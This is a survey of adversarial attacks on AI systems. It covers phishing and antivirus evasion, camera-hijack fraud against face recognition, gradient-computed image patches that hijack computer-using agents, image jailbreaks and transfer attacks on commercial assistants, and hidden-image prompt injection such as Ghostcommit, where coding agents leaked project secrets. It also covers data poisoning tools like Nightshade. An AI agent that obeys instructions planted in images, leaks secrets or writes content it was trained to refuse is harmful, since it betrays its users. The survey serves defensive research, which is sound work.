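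### Queries do not measure labour

Query counts also don't measure human labour, as a contest that security companies ran in 2021 shows. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to change it so that seven detectors missed every page, without altering what a visitor would see. After each attempt, a detector returned its estimated probability that the page was phishing, which contestants had to get below 0.1. The organisers ranked them first by successful evasions and then by number of queries.

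Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The fourth team used about 31 times as many queries as the winners.

The winning team was two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished by day 12. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, so its thousands of queries may have taken very little human effort.

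Elapsed time is not a perfect measure either, because the winners waited to see what others would do. They had planned to build surrogates of the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had needed only a few hundred queries, they switched to elaborate changes based on their knowledge of how web pages work. The contest's rules rewarded them for replacing queries with expert labour. A criminal whose queries are free would have good reason to use more queries to save labour.

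The contestants did not have to keep their changes small. They also received a score after every attempt, unlike the phishers whose pages appeared in the 2022 logs. The contest is therefore better evidence of what skilled people can do with good feedback than of what phishers do.

### Fooling an antivirus program with a video game

Even people who have a copy of the model may find an easier attack than computing a gradient. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber examined a Cylance antivirus product that used a neural network to recognise malicious programs. The product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The model came with the software, so anyone who installed the product could study it.

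Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's product. The product converted each file into 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on strings (pieces of text) in the file. It also had a short list of program families to treat as exceptions, including the video game *Rocket League*. The researchers guessed that Cylance had trained the model to favour the game's strings.

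Researchers bought a video game, extracted its strings and appended them to the hacking tool Mimikatz. This raised the malware detector's score for the tool from −852 to 999, with higher scores meaning safer. They later reduced the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. The same method worked on the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

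CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, reports that the bypass had a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. It warns that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because they would not have to rewrite their malware. Cylance patched the problem within three days of learning of it, though Skylight reported in September that the home edition was still vulnerable. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* said it was unclear how well the method would work on other products.

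The attack resembles small noise in that many harmless-looking additions together pushed the score in the attacker's favour. But the additions were large, and the researchers chose them by working out what the model scored favourably rather than by computing a gradient. They described themselves as "not AI experts". The CERT notice mentions no criminal using the method, so this was a demonstration of a practical attack rather than an observed crime.

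### Replacing the camera's picture

In a tax fraud in China, criminals controlled every pixel of the input to a face-recognition system and used that control to show it a different face. According to AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, two people set up a shell company, gained access to the local government's tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million.

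The attackers had to pass a face-recognition check run by the Shanghai tax office to get into the system. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which reproduces a record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, they did this with an app that took the place of the phone's camera and sent the service a generated video of the victim.

Someone with that much control could also add small noise to a video of their own face so that the model mistook them for the victim, but they would first have to find noise that worked on the tax office's model. A fake video of the victim doesn't require this, and the model may even have recognised the face in it correctly. The system wrongly trusted that the video came from a camera pointed at a living person.

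This method still worked in a more recent test. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that staff at iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, used widely available face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass an identity check under a false name. The test included checks meant to confirm that a live person was present. It took place in a test environment, so unlike the Shanghai case, it involved no victim.

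Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, tested deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that most relevant attackers either cannot make tiny changes to a model's input or have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. For example, an attacker who can change an image's pixels directly can replace the whole image. The team often found weaknesses in the ordinary code that combined the answers of several models, and more accurate models would not fix these weaknesses.

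Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, the testers seldom succeeded on the first try. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that systems stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They don't identify the systems or count the attacks they tried, so their conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measurement of what criminals do.

### What incident databases count

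Keyword searches of incident databases do not give a reliable count of small-noise attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". However, the database includes demonstrations, such as Skylight's account of the Cylance bypass, as well as attacks, and these searches would have missed reports that used other words for an attack.

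MITRE's ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies in autumn 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, which trains security professionals, puts the number at 57 in 2026 and calls them all "real-world" cases. That description is misleading if it suggests 57 crimes, because some of the cases are exercises. PromptRiskDB labels *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* an "exercise", while its page on *Consumer Hardware* labels the Shanghai fraud an "incident". The iProov test is also an exercise.

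MITRE's early *Case Studies Page* already contained this mixture. It presented 11 cases as evidence that attacks were happening outside the laboratory. They included the Shanghai fraud, but also the Cylance bypass and a physical attack on face identification that MITRE listed under its own name.

The growth since then also reflects new kinds of attack. Cunningham and Dotter report that one project produced more than 20 new case studies, but don't say how many describe crimes. The project also expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents. Its first scenarios for testing defences include planting instructions that make a company's chatbot disobey its operator. The larger total therefore doesn't show that small-noise attacks have become more common.

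The catalogue now grades each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades roughly match the distinction between possible, practical and observed attacks, but each grade covers a whole technique. The catalogue treats evading an AI model as one technique, which includes the Shanghai fraud, so a "realized" grade for that technique would not mean that any criminal had computed small noise. AVID files the same fraud under "Adversarial Example", which makes it difficult to count small-noise attacks there too.

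### How much a lack of reports can show

None of these cases is a confirmed criminal use of computed small noise. The criminals blurred logos, covered parts of pictures, added visible noise or supplied a fake video. Yuan, Tang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found evidence of real attacks that used nearly invisible changes to images, and Apruzzese's team still described the evidence as scarce in 2022.

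How much this tells us depends on how likely someone would have been to notice an attack. Let p be the probability we gave, before a search, to criminals using small noise in a particular trade. Let d be the chance that the search would have found it if they were. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the attacks are happening, and a search finds none. The probability falls to about 17% if the search had an 80% chance of finding them, but only to about 47% if it had a 10% chance.

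The chance that an attack would be discovered and reported (d) was probably fairly high for mass advertising, because the campaigns left thousands of pictures online and the researchers checked that their software could recognise computed examples. It was lower for phishing, since the search covered only pages the detector was unsure about. It is lower still for a fraudster who attacks one company once, because the victim may never learn why the model failed, may keep no copy of the input, or may prefer not to publicise the loss. Security teams that consider such attacks unlikely also have little reason to look for them.

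The two searches also examined older material, pictures from 2018 and phishing pages from July 2022. Since then, open-weight models and AI systems that can write attack programs have made noise easier to compute, so the results are weaker evidence of what criminals do in 2026.

A better search would include inputs that a filter had confidently accepted. Investigators could take pages or pictures that later proved malicious, compress or blur them slightly, and run the same filter again. Kurakin's team found that such processing often destroys adversarial noise, so a different result would be a reason to examine the file more closely. The test would not be conclusive, because the labels of ordinary pictures near the filter's threshold can also change, and a careful attacker can make noise that survives compression.

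## Altered images and sound given to AI assistants and agents

Multimodal models take images or sound as well as text and answer in text or actions. People now use them in assistants that read documents and in agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer. An attacker who misleads an agent might get it to send out private files, which is far more useful to the attacker than a wrong label on a photograph. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case where an attack works only if people notice nothing, and agents are the best candidate so far.

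### From pixels to words and actions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words that it represents as lists of numbers. To let it handle pictures, developers add a network called an image encoder, which divides a picture into small squares and turns them into image tokens, lists of numbers in the same form. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how this works in PaliGemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google. The software joins the image tokens to the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes them together. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

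An attacker who has a multimodal model's weights can compute how each pixel affects the score of any word. The model can produce any word in its vocabulary, so the attacker has far more outputs to choose from than with a two-label traffic-light classifier, which can only confuse "stop" with "go".

NVIDIA researchers attacked PaliGemma 2 using a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?" They knew the model's weights and the question, and could change every pixel. The model answered "stop" to the original picture. After 4 steps of projected gradient descent, "stop" still scored 1.3 points higher than "go", but after 20 steps "go" led by 8.1 points. The scores are on a natural-log scale, so "go" had risen from about a quarter as probable as "stop" to about 3,400 times as probable. The researchers say this took little change to the picture. They used the same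 method to make the model answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

This was a demonstration on one picture, so it gives no success rate. When the researchers confined the changes to a small square, as on a sticker, the attack became so sensitive to position and light that they thought it unlikely to work in the street without further computation. A patch is much easier to use in a screenshot, because no camera has to capture the attacker's pixels. NVIDIA gives the example of a banner advertisement in a browser, which an attacker could control.

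Making an agent take a chosen action is harder than changing one word of its output. An agent acts by writing a command, often several lines of code, which other software carries out. A single wrong token can make the command useless. Suppose the noise gives each token the attacker wants a probability of 0.9, whatever the other tokens are. The model will produce a 4-token answer correctly 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but a 52-token command only 0.4% of the time (0.9⁵²). To produce the 52-token command in more than half of attempts, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.99 for every token. The task is easier if the system always picks the most probable token, because each token the attacker wants then only has to be more probable than any alternative.

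### Why an attacker might want invisible noise

Suppose an attacker posts a picture on social media, hoping that AI agents will load the page. If the picture contains a readable instruction to send private files to a stranger, other users may report it and a moderator may take it down. A picture that uses faint noise to the same end could stay up for months. A user who glances at the page sees an ordinary post, and may not be watching when the agent acts on it. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent captures the picture when it takes a screenshot of the page.

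The people who could intervene may therefore see the picture but not find out what the agent does with it until it is too late. The examples in the 2018 argument, such as stop signs and stolen phones, did not have this combination.

The attacker still chooses the picture. Nobody on the site has an original to compare it with, so it only has to look innocent. Invisible noise would be convenient, but the attacker doesn't need to keep the noise within the usual small limit.

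### Image patches against computer-using agents

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) computed noise to attack agents that operate Windows. These agents take a screenshot and pass it to a screen parser, which finds and numbers the buttons, text and icons. A multimodal model receives the marked screenshot, the user's request and notes on earlier steps. It then writes commands that other software carries out by clicking the mouse, pressing keys or running programs.

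The researchers assumed that the attacker controls only one picture, which covers about one-seventh of the screen and appears in a social media post or on the desktop background. The noise had to survive resizing and not cause the parser to draw its numbered boxes over the picture. The researchers knew the weights of their target, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision. They let each pixel value change by up to 25/255, about three times the common limit. On the desktop, however, they faded the noise towards the edges, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

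The researchers tried to make the agent write one of two harmful commands. One, 33 tokens long, overloaded the computer's memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. They counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the exact command. Noise computed for one request and one screen always worked for that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on other screens.

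To fix this, they searched for noise that worked across 12 requests and 12 screens at once, much as Athalye's team had averaged over viewpoints. They then tested it on requests and screens they hadn't used in the search. The table shows the range of success rates across the two commands and, where they tested both, the two picture positions. "Temperature" sets how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

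| New conditions in the test | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New request and screens, with the picture reached after several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| A different model | 0% | 0% |

The last row comes from a separate patch, computed on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once. It worked at least nine times in ten on each of them, even at temperature 1. It never worked on a fourth version, which was the same size as one of the three and differed from it mainly in not having been later trained to follow instructions. In this test, even a model closely related to the target was too poor a surrogate for producing one exact command. Aichberger and colleagues cite two other teams who also found that computed images rarely carry over between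 multimodal models.

The set-up also favoured the attacker in other ways. The post always appeared first in the feed, and no desktop icon covered the patch. The researchers placed the patches directly in the screenshots, so the noise did not have to survive any compression a social media site might apply. They mention recompression and blurring as possible defences, but an attacker could probably allow for some of this when computing the noise, as uploaders of ordinary images do.

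Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a low success rate could matter. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that worked on one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. A hijacked agent might also share the picture and expose other agents to it. But the noise did not carry over to other models, so the attack's reach depends on how many people run agents on models whose weights the attacker has. If most agents run on models with secret weights, posting the picture more widely doesn't help the attacker reach them.

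### Pictures that get past a chatbot's safeguards

Other researchers use altered images to make a model write things that its developer trained it to refuse. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, attacked BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two open models for which they had the weights. Instead of setting a fixed budget, they searched for the image x′ that made the following sum as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² + c · L(x′)

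The first part is the average squared change across the N values in the original image x. L is the loss on 66 derogatory sentences, and it falls as the model becomes more likely to write them. The number c sets how much visible change the attacker accepts for more harmful output.

The researchers paired the images with text prompts from a collection made to test for toxic language. On BLIP-2, the share of harmful answers rose from 33.7% with the original image to 62.8% with ordinary repeated noise at a budget of 16/255, and to 69.2% with the new attack. The new attack made more difference on MiniGPT-4, where 66.4% of answers were harmful, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary noise and 28.0% for the original image.

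Mia and Amini's own measurements cast doubt on their claim that the changes to their images are imperceptible. The altered image scored 0.474 for structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, while the image with ordinary noise at 16/255 scored 0.598. By a second measure, based on a neural network's responses, the altered image was also further from the original. The attack may therefore have been stronger partly because it changed the picture more.

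Whether the noise in this attack needs to be invisible depends on who will see the picture. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) gives the example of an altered picture of a stoplight that led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. A person who wants that advice uploads the picture themselves, so they could use one full of obvious noise, or try to talk the model into answering. Invisible noise would help someone who slips a picture into another person's system, for example to make a shop's chatbot insult its customers. Zimmerman reports Amini's warning that small businesses often use lightly protected models, but the attacker would still need the weights of the model the business had chosen.

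### Transfer to commercial assistants

The largest commercial assistants run on models with secret weights, so attackers must use transfer or query attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made transfer attacks much more effective. They altered one picture so that three open image encoders gave it nearly the same internal numbers as a second picture, comparing a different random crop of the altered picture at each step. This made the noise carry recognisable details of the second picture, whereas the noise in earlier attacks had looked more like an even haze.

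To judge success, they asked the commercial model to describe both pictures and had a language model rate how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also listed keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered one. These are their results for 100 pictures:

| Noise budget and test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
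|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, similar description | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255, similar description | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255, similar description | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 16/255, all keywords present | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The paper's title claims a success rate above 90%, which holds for OpenAI's models at the largest noise limit and on the lenient test. People can often spot the noise at that limit. But the attack on GPT-4o still worked 82% of the time at the common limit of 8, so an attacker can use noise that most people would miss to make this model misidentify what a picture shows.

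Models that reason at length before answering did no better. OpenAI's o1 gave a similar description in 94% of cases, and Claude 3.7 did so in 37% without extended reasoning and 35% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens in text, after the same image encoder has misread the picture.

Later models are also vulnerable. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to control how models described a picture and, judging success leniently, report success rates of 81% on GPT-4o, 56% on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini 2.5 and 8% on Claude 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions tested. The two sets of tests differ too much to compare their rates, but in both, Anthropic's models were much harder to mislead than the others.

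A false description alone could misinform a blind user who relies on an assistant to describe pictures, or might lead a shopping agent to buy the wrong product. An attacker has more control if they can make the model write words they choose. Promptfoo's *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software company's database of weaknesses, describes hidden triggers that make a commercial model answer "None of the above" whatever the user asks about the picture. That is a fixed phrase of a few tokens, whereas a command that sends out a user's files needs the right function name and details in the right format.

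In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), Meta's researchers report that attackers who could not see a model's weights had already achieved nearly perfect success rates with injected text. Image attacks had been "substantially less effective" at getting leading commercial models to do serious harm, because that requires the model to write a long string exactly. The researchers were introducing an image attack to overcome this, so their assessment applies to earlier methods.

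### Messages that people overlook

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. If the instructions are in a picture, the model can read the words correctly and still wrongly treat them as an order. The attacker needs a way to keep people from noticing the words, but doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model.

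One attack exploits the software that shrinks large pictures before a model receives them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once shrunk. When a picture is shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 100 old ones, but some common resizing software calculates the new pixel from only 16 of them and gives a few of those much more weight than the rest. Changes to these few pixels can therefore dominate the small picture but be hard to see in the large one.

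The security company's researchers made this work on Google's Gemini in several forms, including its website and command-line tool, as well as on Google Assistant and Genspark, an AI agent. In their main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool an ordinary-looking picture, and the tool sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also depended on a default setting that let the tool take any action through Zapier, a service that links apps, without asking the user.

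The attacker must compute the changes for the resizing software rather than the model. The researchers first sent each system test patterns to find out which resizing method it used. An attacker needs much less information for this than to compute noise against the model itself, and the same picture could work on any model that receives images from the same software.

Hiding instructions in faint lettering takes even less effort. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep hid instructions in pictures using near-invisible text, such as white letters on a white background. Distorted text also got past scanners that look for words in pictures, but the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model added a login system with an administrator account for the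 attacker. DeepKeep says the method worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company sells protection against such attacks, and the article gives no success rates, so this is evidence that the attack is possible but not of how often it works.

Sometimes people don't look at the picture. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (July 2026) describes a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, against AI tools that write and review software. The team proposed a change to a software project, and the change included a picture containing instructions. A file of project rules included an instruction for coding agents to consult the picture. When an agent later worked on an unrelated task, it followed the picture's instructions, looked up the project's passwords and keys, and wrote them into the code in disguised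 form.

The team had first written the instruction as ordinary text. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught that version at once and marked it as a serious threat. The team got past both by putting the instruction in a picture. DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026) adds that human reviewers tend to read the code and ignore attached images, so disguising the instruction with computed noise would have gained the attacker nothing.

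The result also depended on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet as the model, the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets, while Anthropic's Claude Code recognised the instruction and refused. DCOD concludes that resistance depends on this software and not on the model. The comparison shows that the software matters, but because all three tools used the same model, it cannot show that the choice of model makes no difference.

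### Sound

Hidden voice commands were among the few early adversarial attacks that an attacker had an obvious reason to conceal. But Gilmer and colleagues noted that a voice assistant might reveal the attack by confirming the command aloud.

Agents remove this weakness in some settings. For example, software that listens to a meeting and then sends emails can act without speaking. The people in the meeting hear the same sound the model receives, but they may not see the emails until later.

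The arithmetic that makes small noise effective in images also applies to sound. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 values per second of audio, so a five-second recording contains 80,000, about half as many as an image given to a typical classifier. An attacker who uploads a sound file controls every value, but one who plays the sound in a room faces problems much like those of a printed picture, because the loudspeaker, echoes and microphone all alter the sound.

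A recording, like a picture, can change when software shrinks it. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers could use for prompt injection. Software that reduces the number of values per second in a recording turns the highest tones into lower ones unless it filters them out first. For example, when software without a filter reduces a recording from 48,000 values per second to 16,000, a tone at 22,000 hertz, too high for people to hear, becomes one at 6,000 hertz, well within the range of speech. The model would then receive a sound that nobody in the room had heard. As with the shrunken pictures, the attacker would exploit the software that processes the input before it reaches the model, and would not need the model's weights.

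### When noise has an advantage over words

A person looking at a web page can miss both computed noise and hidden words. The two differ in how much the attacker has to know and in what someone would find by checking the exact picture that reaches the model.

| What hides the attack | What the attacker has to know | Would checking the model's exact input reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computed noise | The weights, or a close surrogate | Probably not, if the noise is faint |
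| A message that appears after shrinking | How the system resizes pictures | Yes, as readable text |
| Faint text | Very little | Yes, if someone raises the contrast |
| Readable text in a picture nobody opens | What reviewers skip | Yes, at a glance |

Trail of Bits recommends that systems always show users the picture as the model receives it. This would expose a message that appears only after shrinking, but would do little against noise, which looks harmless at either size. A scanner that looks for text in pictures would also miss the noise, which contains none. The hidden order that Claude Code refused was an instruction it could recognise, but the noise in Aichberger's experiments contained no instruction and raised the probability of the harmful command directly. Training a model not to follow instructions in pictures may therefore not protect it against such noise.

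Computed noise could become more attractive to attackers if companies block the easier methods. So far they have done so only partly, and some have done much better than others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a benchmark that covers prompt injection in general, not only in images. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. If that rate held on the open web, a malicious page loaded by 10,000 such agents would hijack about 20 of them.

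A model that is hard to mislead with words may also be hard to mislead with noise. In the tests by Li's and Ding's teams, earlier Claude models also resisted transferred noise best, and those attacks only had to change a description. An attacker can compute noise that works against an agent built on an open-weight model, but words may work too. Aichberger and colleagues cite experiments in which human-written instructions, and even simple pop-up windows, misled computer-using agents. Small noise therefore helps an attacker most when they have the weights of the agent's model and the system already catches written instructions in pictures.

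## Small noise that people add to protect their own images

Some people add computed noise to their own pictures before posting them, to stop strangers and companies from using the pictures to train useful models. Two of the usual objections to small noise don't apply here. The owner can change every pixel in the file, and has a good reason to keep the changes small because friends or customers still have to like the picture.

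Protective noise has to work on a model that somebody later trains on the altered pictures, whereas most attacks described so far add noise to a finished model's input. Researchers call tampering with a model's training data "data poisoning".

### How Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade work

One group at the University of Chicago developed all three of the best-known tools. Each uses a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (its features), so that similar pictures get similar lists. The tool searches for noise δ that moves the features of the owner's picture x towards those of a different picture t:

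minimise D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), with the visible change kept below p

Here Φ is the feature extractor, D is the distance between two lists, and p is the perturbation budget. Glaze and Nightshade measure visible change with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures. The tools differ mainly in which picture they use as the target.

| Tool | Target picture t | What a model trained on the results should get wrong |
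|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | A photograph of a very different person | The user's face |
| Glaze | The same artwork repainted in another style | The artist's style |
| Nightshade | A generated picture of something else | The meaning of a word, such as "dog" |

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, illustrate the first tool with the actors Gwyneth Paltrow and Patrick Dempsey. The noise gives Paltrow's photographs features close to Dempsey's. A face-search company that collects these photographs learns the wrong features for her name. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, its features are far from those the company learned, so the system names someone else. The researchers reported at least 95% protection. They also trained services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on altered photographs of themselves, and none then recognised them in ordinary ones. But they warned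 that a company with many unaltered photographs of a user could undo the protection.

Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. A copyist downloads about 20 works and uses them to fine-tune (train further) an open image generator, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe the defence in three steps:

1. The program picks a style well away from the artist's own. It ranks candidate styles by how far their features lie from the artist's, then chooses one at random from between the middle of the ranking and the 75th percentile.
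2. An existing image model repaints each work in that style but keeps the same scene.
3. The program computes noise that moves the original's features towards those of the repainted version. Since both show the same scene, little of the noise goes into disguising objects and most of it affects style.

A generator trained on these works should produce images in the wrong style when someone asks for the artist's style. Artists judged the protection successful in about 93% of their ratings at the standard noise budget of 0.05, compared with about 5% without any noise. They also counted it as a success if the copies were bad.

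More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post work altered at the standard budget. Nearly a third would post it at four times that budget, where the noise is clearly visible. Many already posted low-resolution copies or added watermarks. Artists therefore prefer faint noise, but some would accept visible noise for better protection, much like the attackers who can choose a larger budget.

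### Poisoning a word

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the general model that everyone uses. It relies on the fact that even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures for any one word. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1% have captions containing "dog".

To poison "dog", the program selects captions strongly about dogs and generates pictures of, say, cats. It then alters each caption's real photograph until its features resemble a cat's. A person checking the result sees a dog with a suitable caption, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

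The researchers updated three existing generators with 100,000 new pictures each and trained a fourth from scratch on a million. About 50 poisoned pictures made the models draw the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and 200 did so more than 84% of the time. Attaching dog captions to ordinary pictures of cats took 500 to 1,000 examples to work. When the researchers computed the noise on a different generator, 200 poisoned pictures still worked in 72–90% of cases.

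These numbers depend on how much clean data the model receives. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the same subject, and averaged 2% of it. If that held for the 600,000 dog pictures in the large collection, an attacker would need about 12,000 poisoned ones. This estimate is far beyond the range the researchers tested, but it suggests that the figure of 100 pictures applies better to a small update than to a large model trained from scratch.

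The researchers also poisoned 250 words in one model, using 100 poisoned pictures for each word, and the model then drew badly even when asked for other things. If they added these 25,000 pictures to the usual 100,000 clean ones, a fifth of the new training data was poisoned.

### Millions of downloads

People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021. Shan and colleagues reported 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, three months after its release. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the work, counted five million in the first 21 months, and it puts the later total at almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists* later reported more than 1.6 million.

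People protecting their own images are the clearest case of computed small noise being used outside research. Artists and ordinary web users run an attack program on their own computers because they want its effect, whereas nobody has confirmed a case of criminal use. Download counts do not show how many pictures people altered, since one person may download several versions and use none of them. They also do not show whether the noise worked, because an artist who posts an altered painting usually never learns which companies copied it, what they did to it before training, or what their models learned from it.

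### Why the model's owner has the advantage

The main weakness of protective noise is that its user has to act first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that once a company has copied a photograph, the user can no longer change the noise in it. The company can keep the photograph for years and try any new method on it. Since a face changes slowly, a picture taken at 20 can still identify someone at 30.

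The researchers tested this with more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity played the user, and the researchers altered about 70% of that person's photographs, which were all the ones in the company's collection. They then tried to recognise the person in the remaining, unaltered photographs, and averaged the results over 20 celebrities. They used two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, all at their strongest settings.

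The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model, which misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time and unprotected ones only 8% of the time. The researchers then ran a tool on photographs of half of the celebrities and trained the model to give each person's altered and unaltered pictures the same name. Any company could do the same, because the tool is public. After this training, the model recognised protected users as accurately as unprotected ones. The researchers also trained a detector of altered pictures on photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

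This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker can compute new noise against the improved model. Here the noise is already fixed, so the company only has to resist that kind.

A company may not need to know about the tool to defeat it. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 always caused errors in the model it was designed against, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey misled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. They concluded that a company could wait for better models.

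The dates slightly weaken this evidence that the noise fails against later models. MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so these failures show that the noise transferred poorly to unfamiliar models, including some that already existed. A separate test on ImageNet supports the claim more directly. Noise computed against four leading networks from 2015 worked well on other networks of that period and hardly at all on much later ones.

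Updating the tool does not protect pictures that users have already posted. When half of a user's photographs carried noise from the first version of Fawkes and half carried noise from the updated version, the error rate on the model that the update was designed to fool fell from 100% to 6%. Even one unaltered photograph greatly weakened the protection, and a company could use only pictures posted before such tools existed.

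The tests may have favoured the company, because the photographs came from curated collections and only one person at a time used a tool. They also favoured the user, because every photograph was already aligned and of a fixed size, so the noise did not have to survive unknown processing. The argument about timing does not depend on those details, and it also explains why protective noise is harder to sustain than an attack on a filter. Someone attacking a filter can study the finished model and adapt to it, but a person protecting a photograph has to guess what every later model will be like.

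### Cleaning protected artworks

Glaze's developers, Shan and colleagues, tested the main method from this work. They trained an image generator to resist the noise before using it to copy an artist, and artists still rated the protection successful at least 88.7% of the time. Their explanation for the difference is that a slight remaining shift in the features usually doesn't change the name a face recogniser returns, but it can change the style of a generated painting. The extra training also made the paintings worse.

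A copyist can instead clean the artworks before training on them. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that ready-made methods such as image upscaling were enough to do this. After a user study, they concluded that people could easily bypass all existing protections and that the tools gave artists a "false sense of security".

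*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes one such method, Noisy Upscaling, in which the copyist adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs an AI upscaler on it. The random noise probably masks much of the computed pattern, and the upscaler replaces both with the kind of detail that pictures normally have. Glaze's developers had also tried an upscaler, but they ran it on the finished imitations, after the generator had already learned from the protected works. The order of the steps may explain much of the difference in results.

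LightShed takes advantage of the fact that anyone can download the protection tools. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to make protected pictures from which their system could learn what the noise looks like. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a network tries to reconstruct only the noise in a picture. A measure of how varied the reconstructed noise is then decides whether the picture counts as protected. If it does, the system subtracts the noise:

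cleaned picture = protected picture − reconstructed noise

LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. That figure doesn't measure how well a model learns from the cleaned pictures, though Foerster and colleagues report that removing the noise was effective too. LightShed also worked on Glaze, and a single trained model could recognise noise from different tools.

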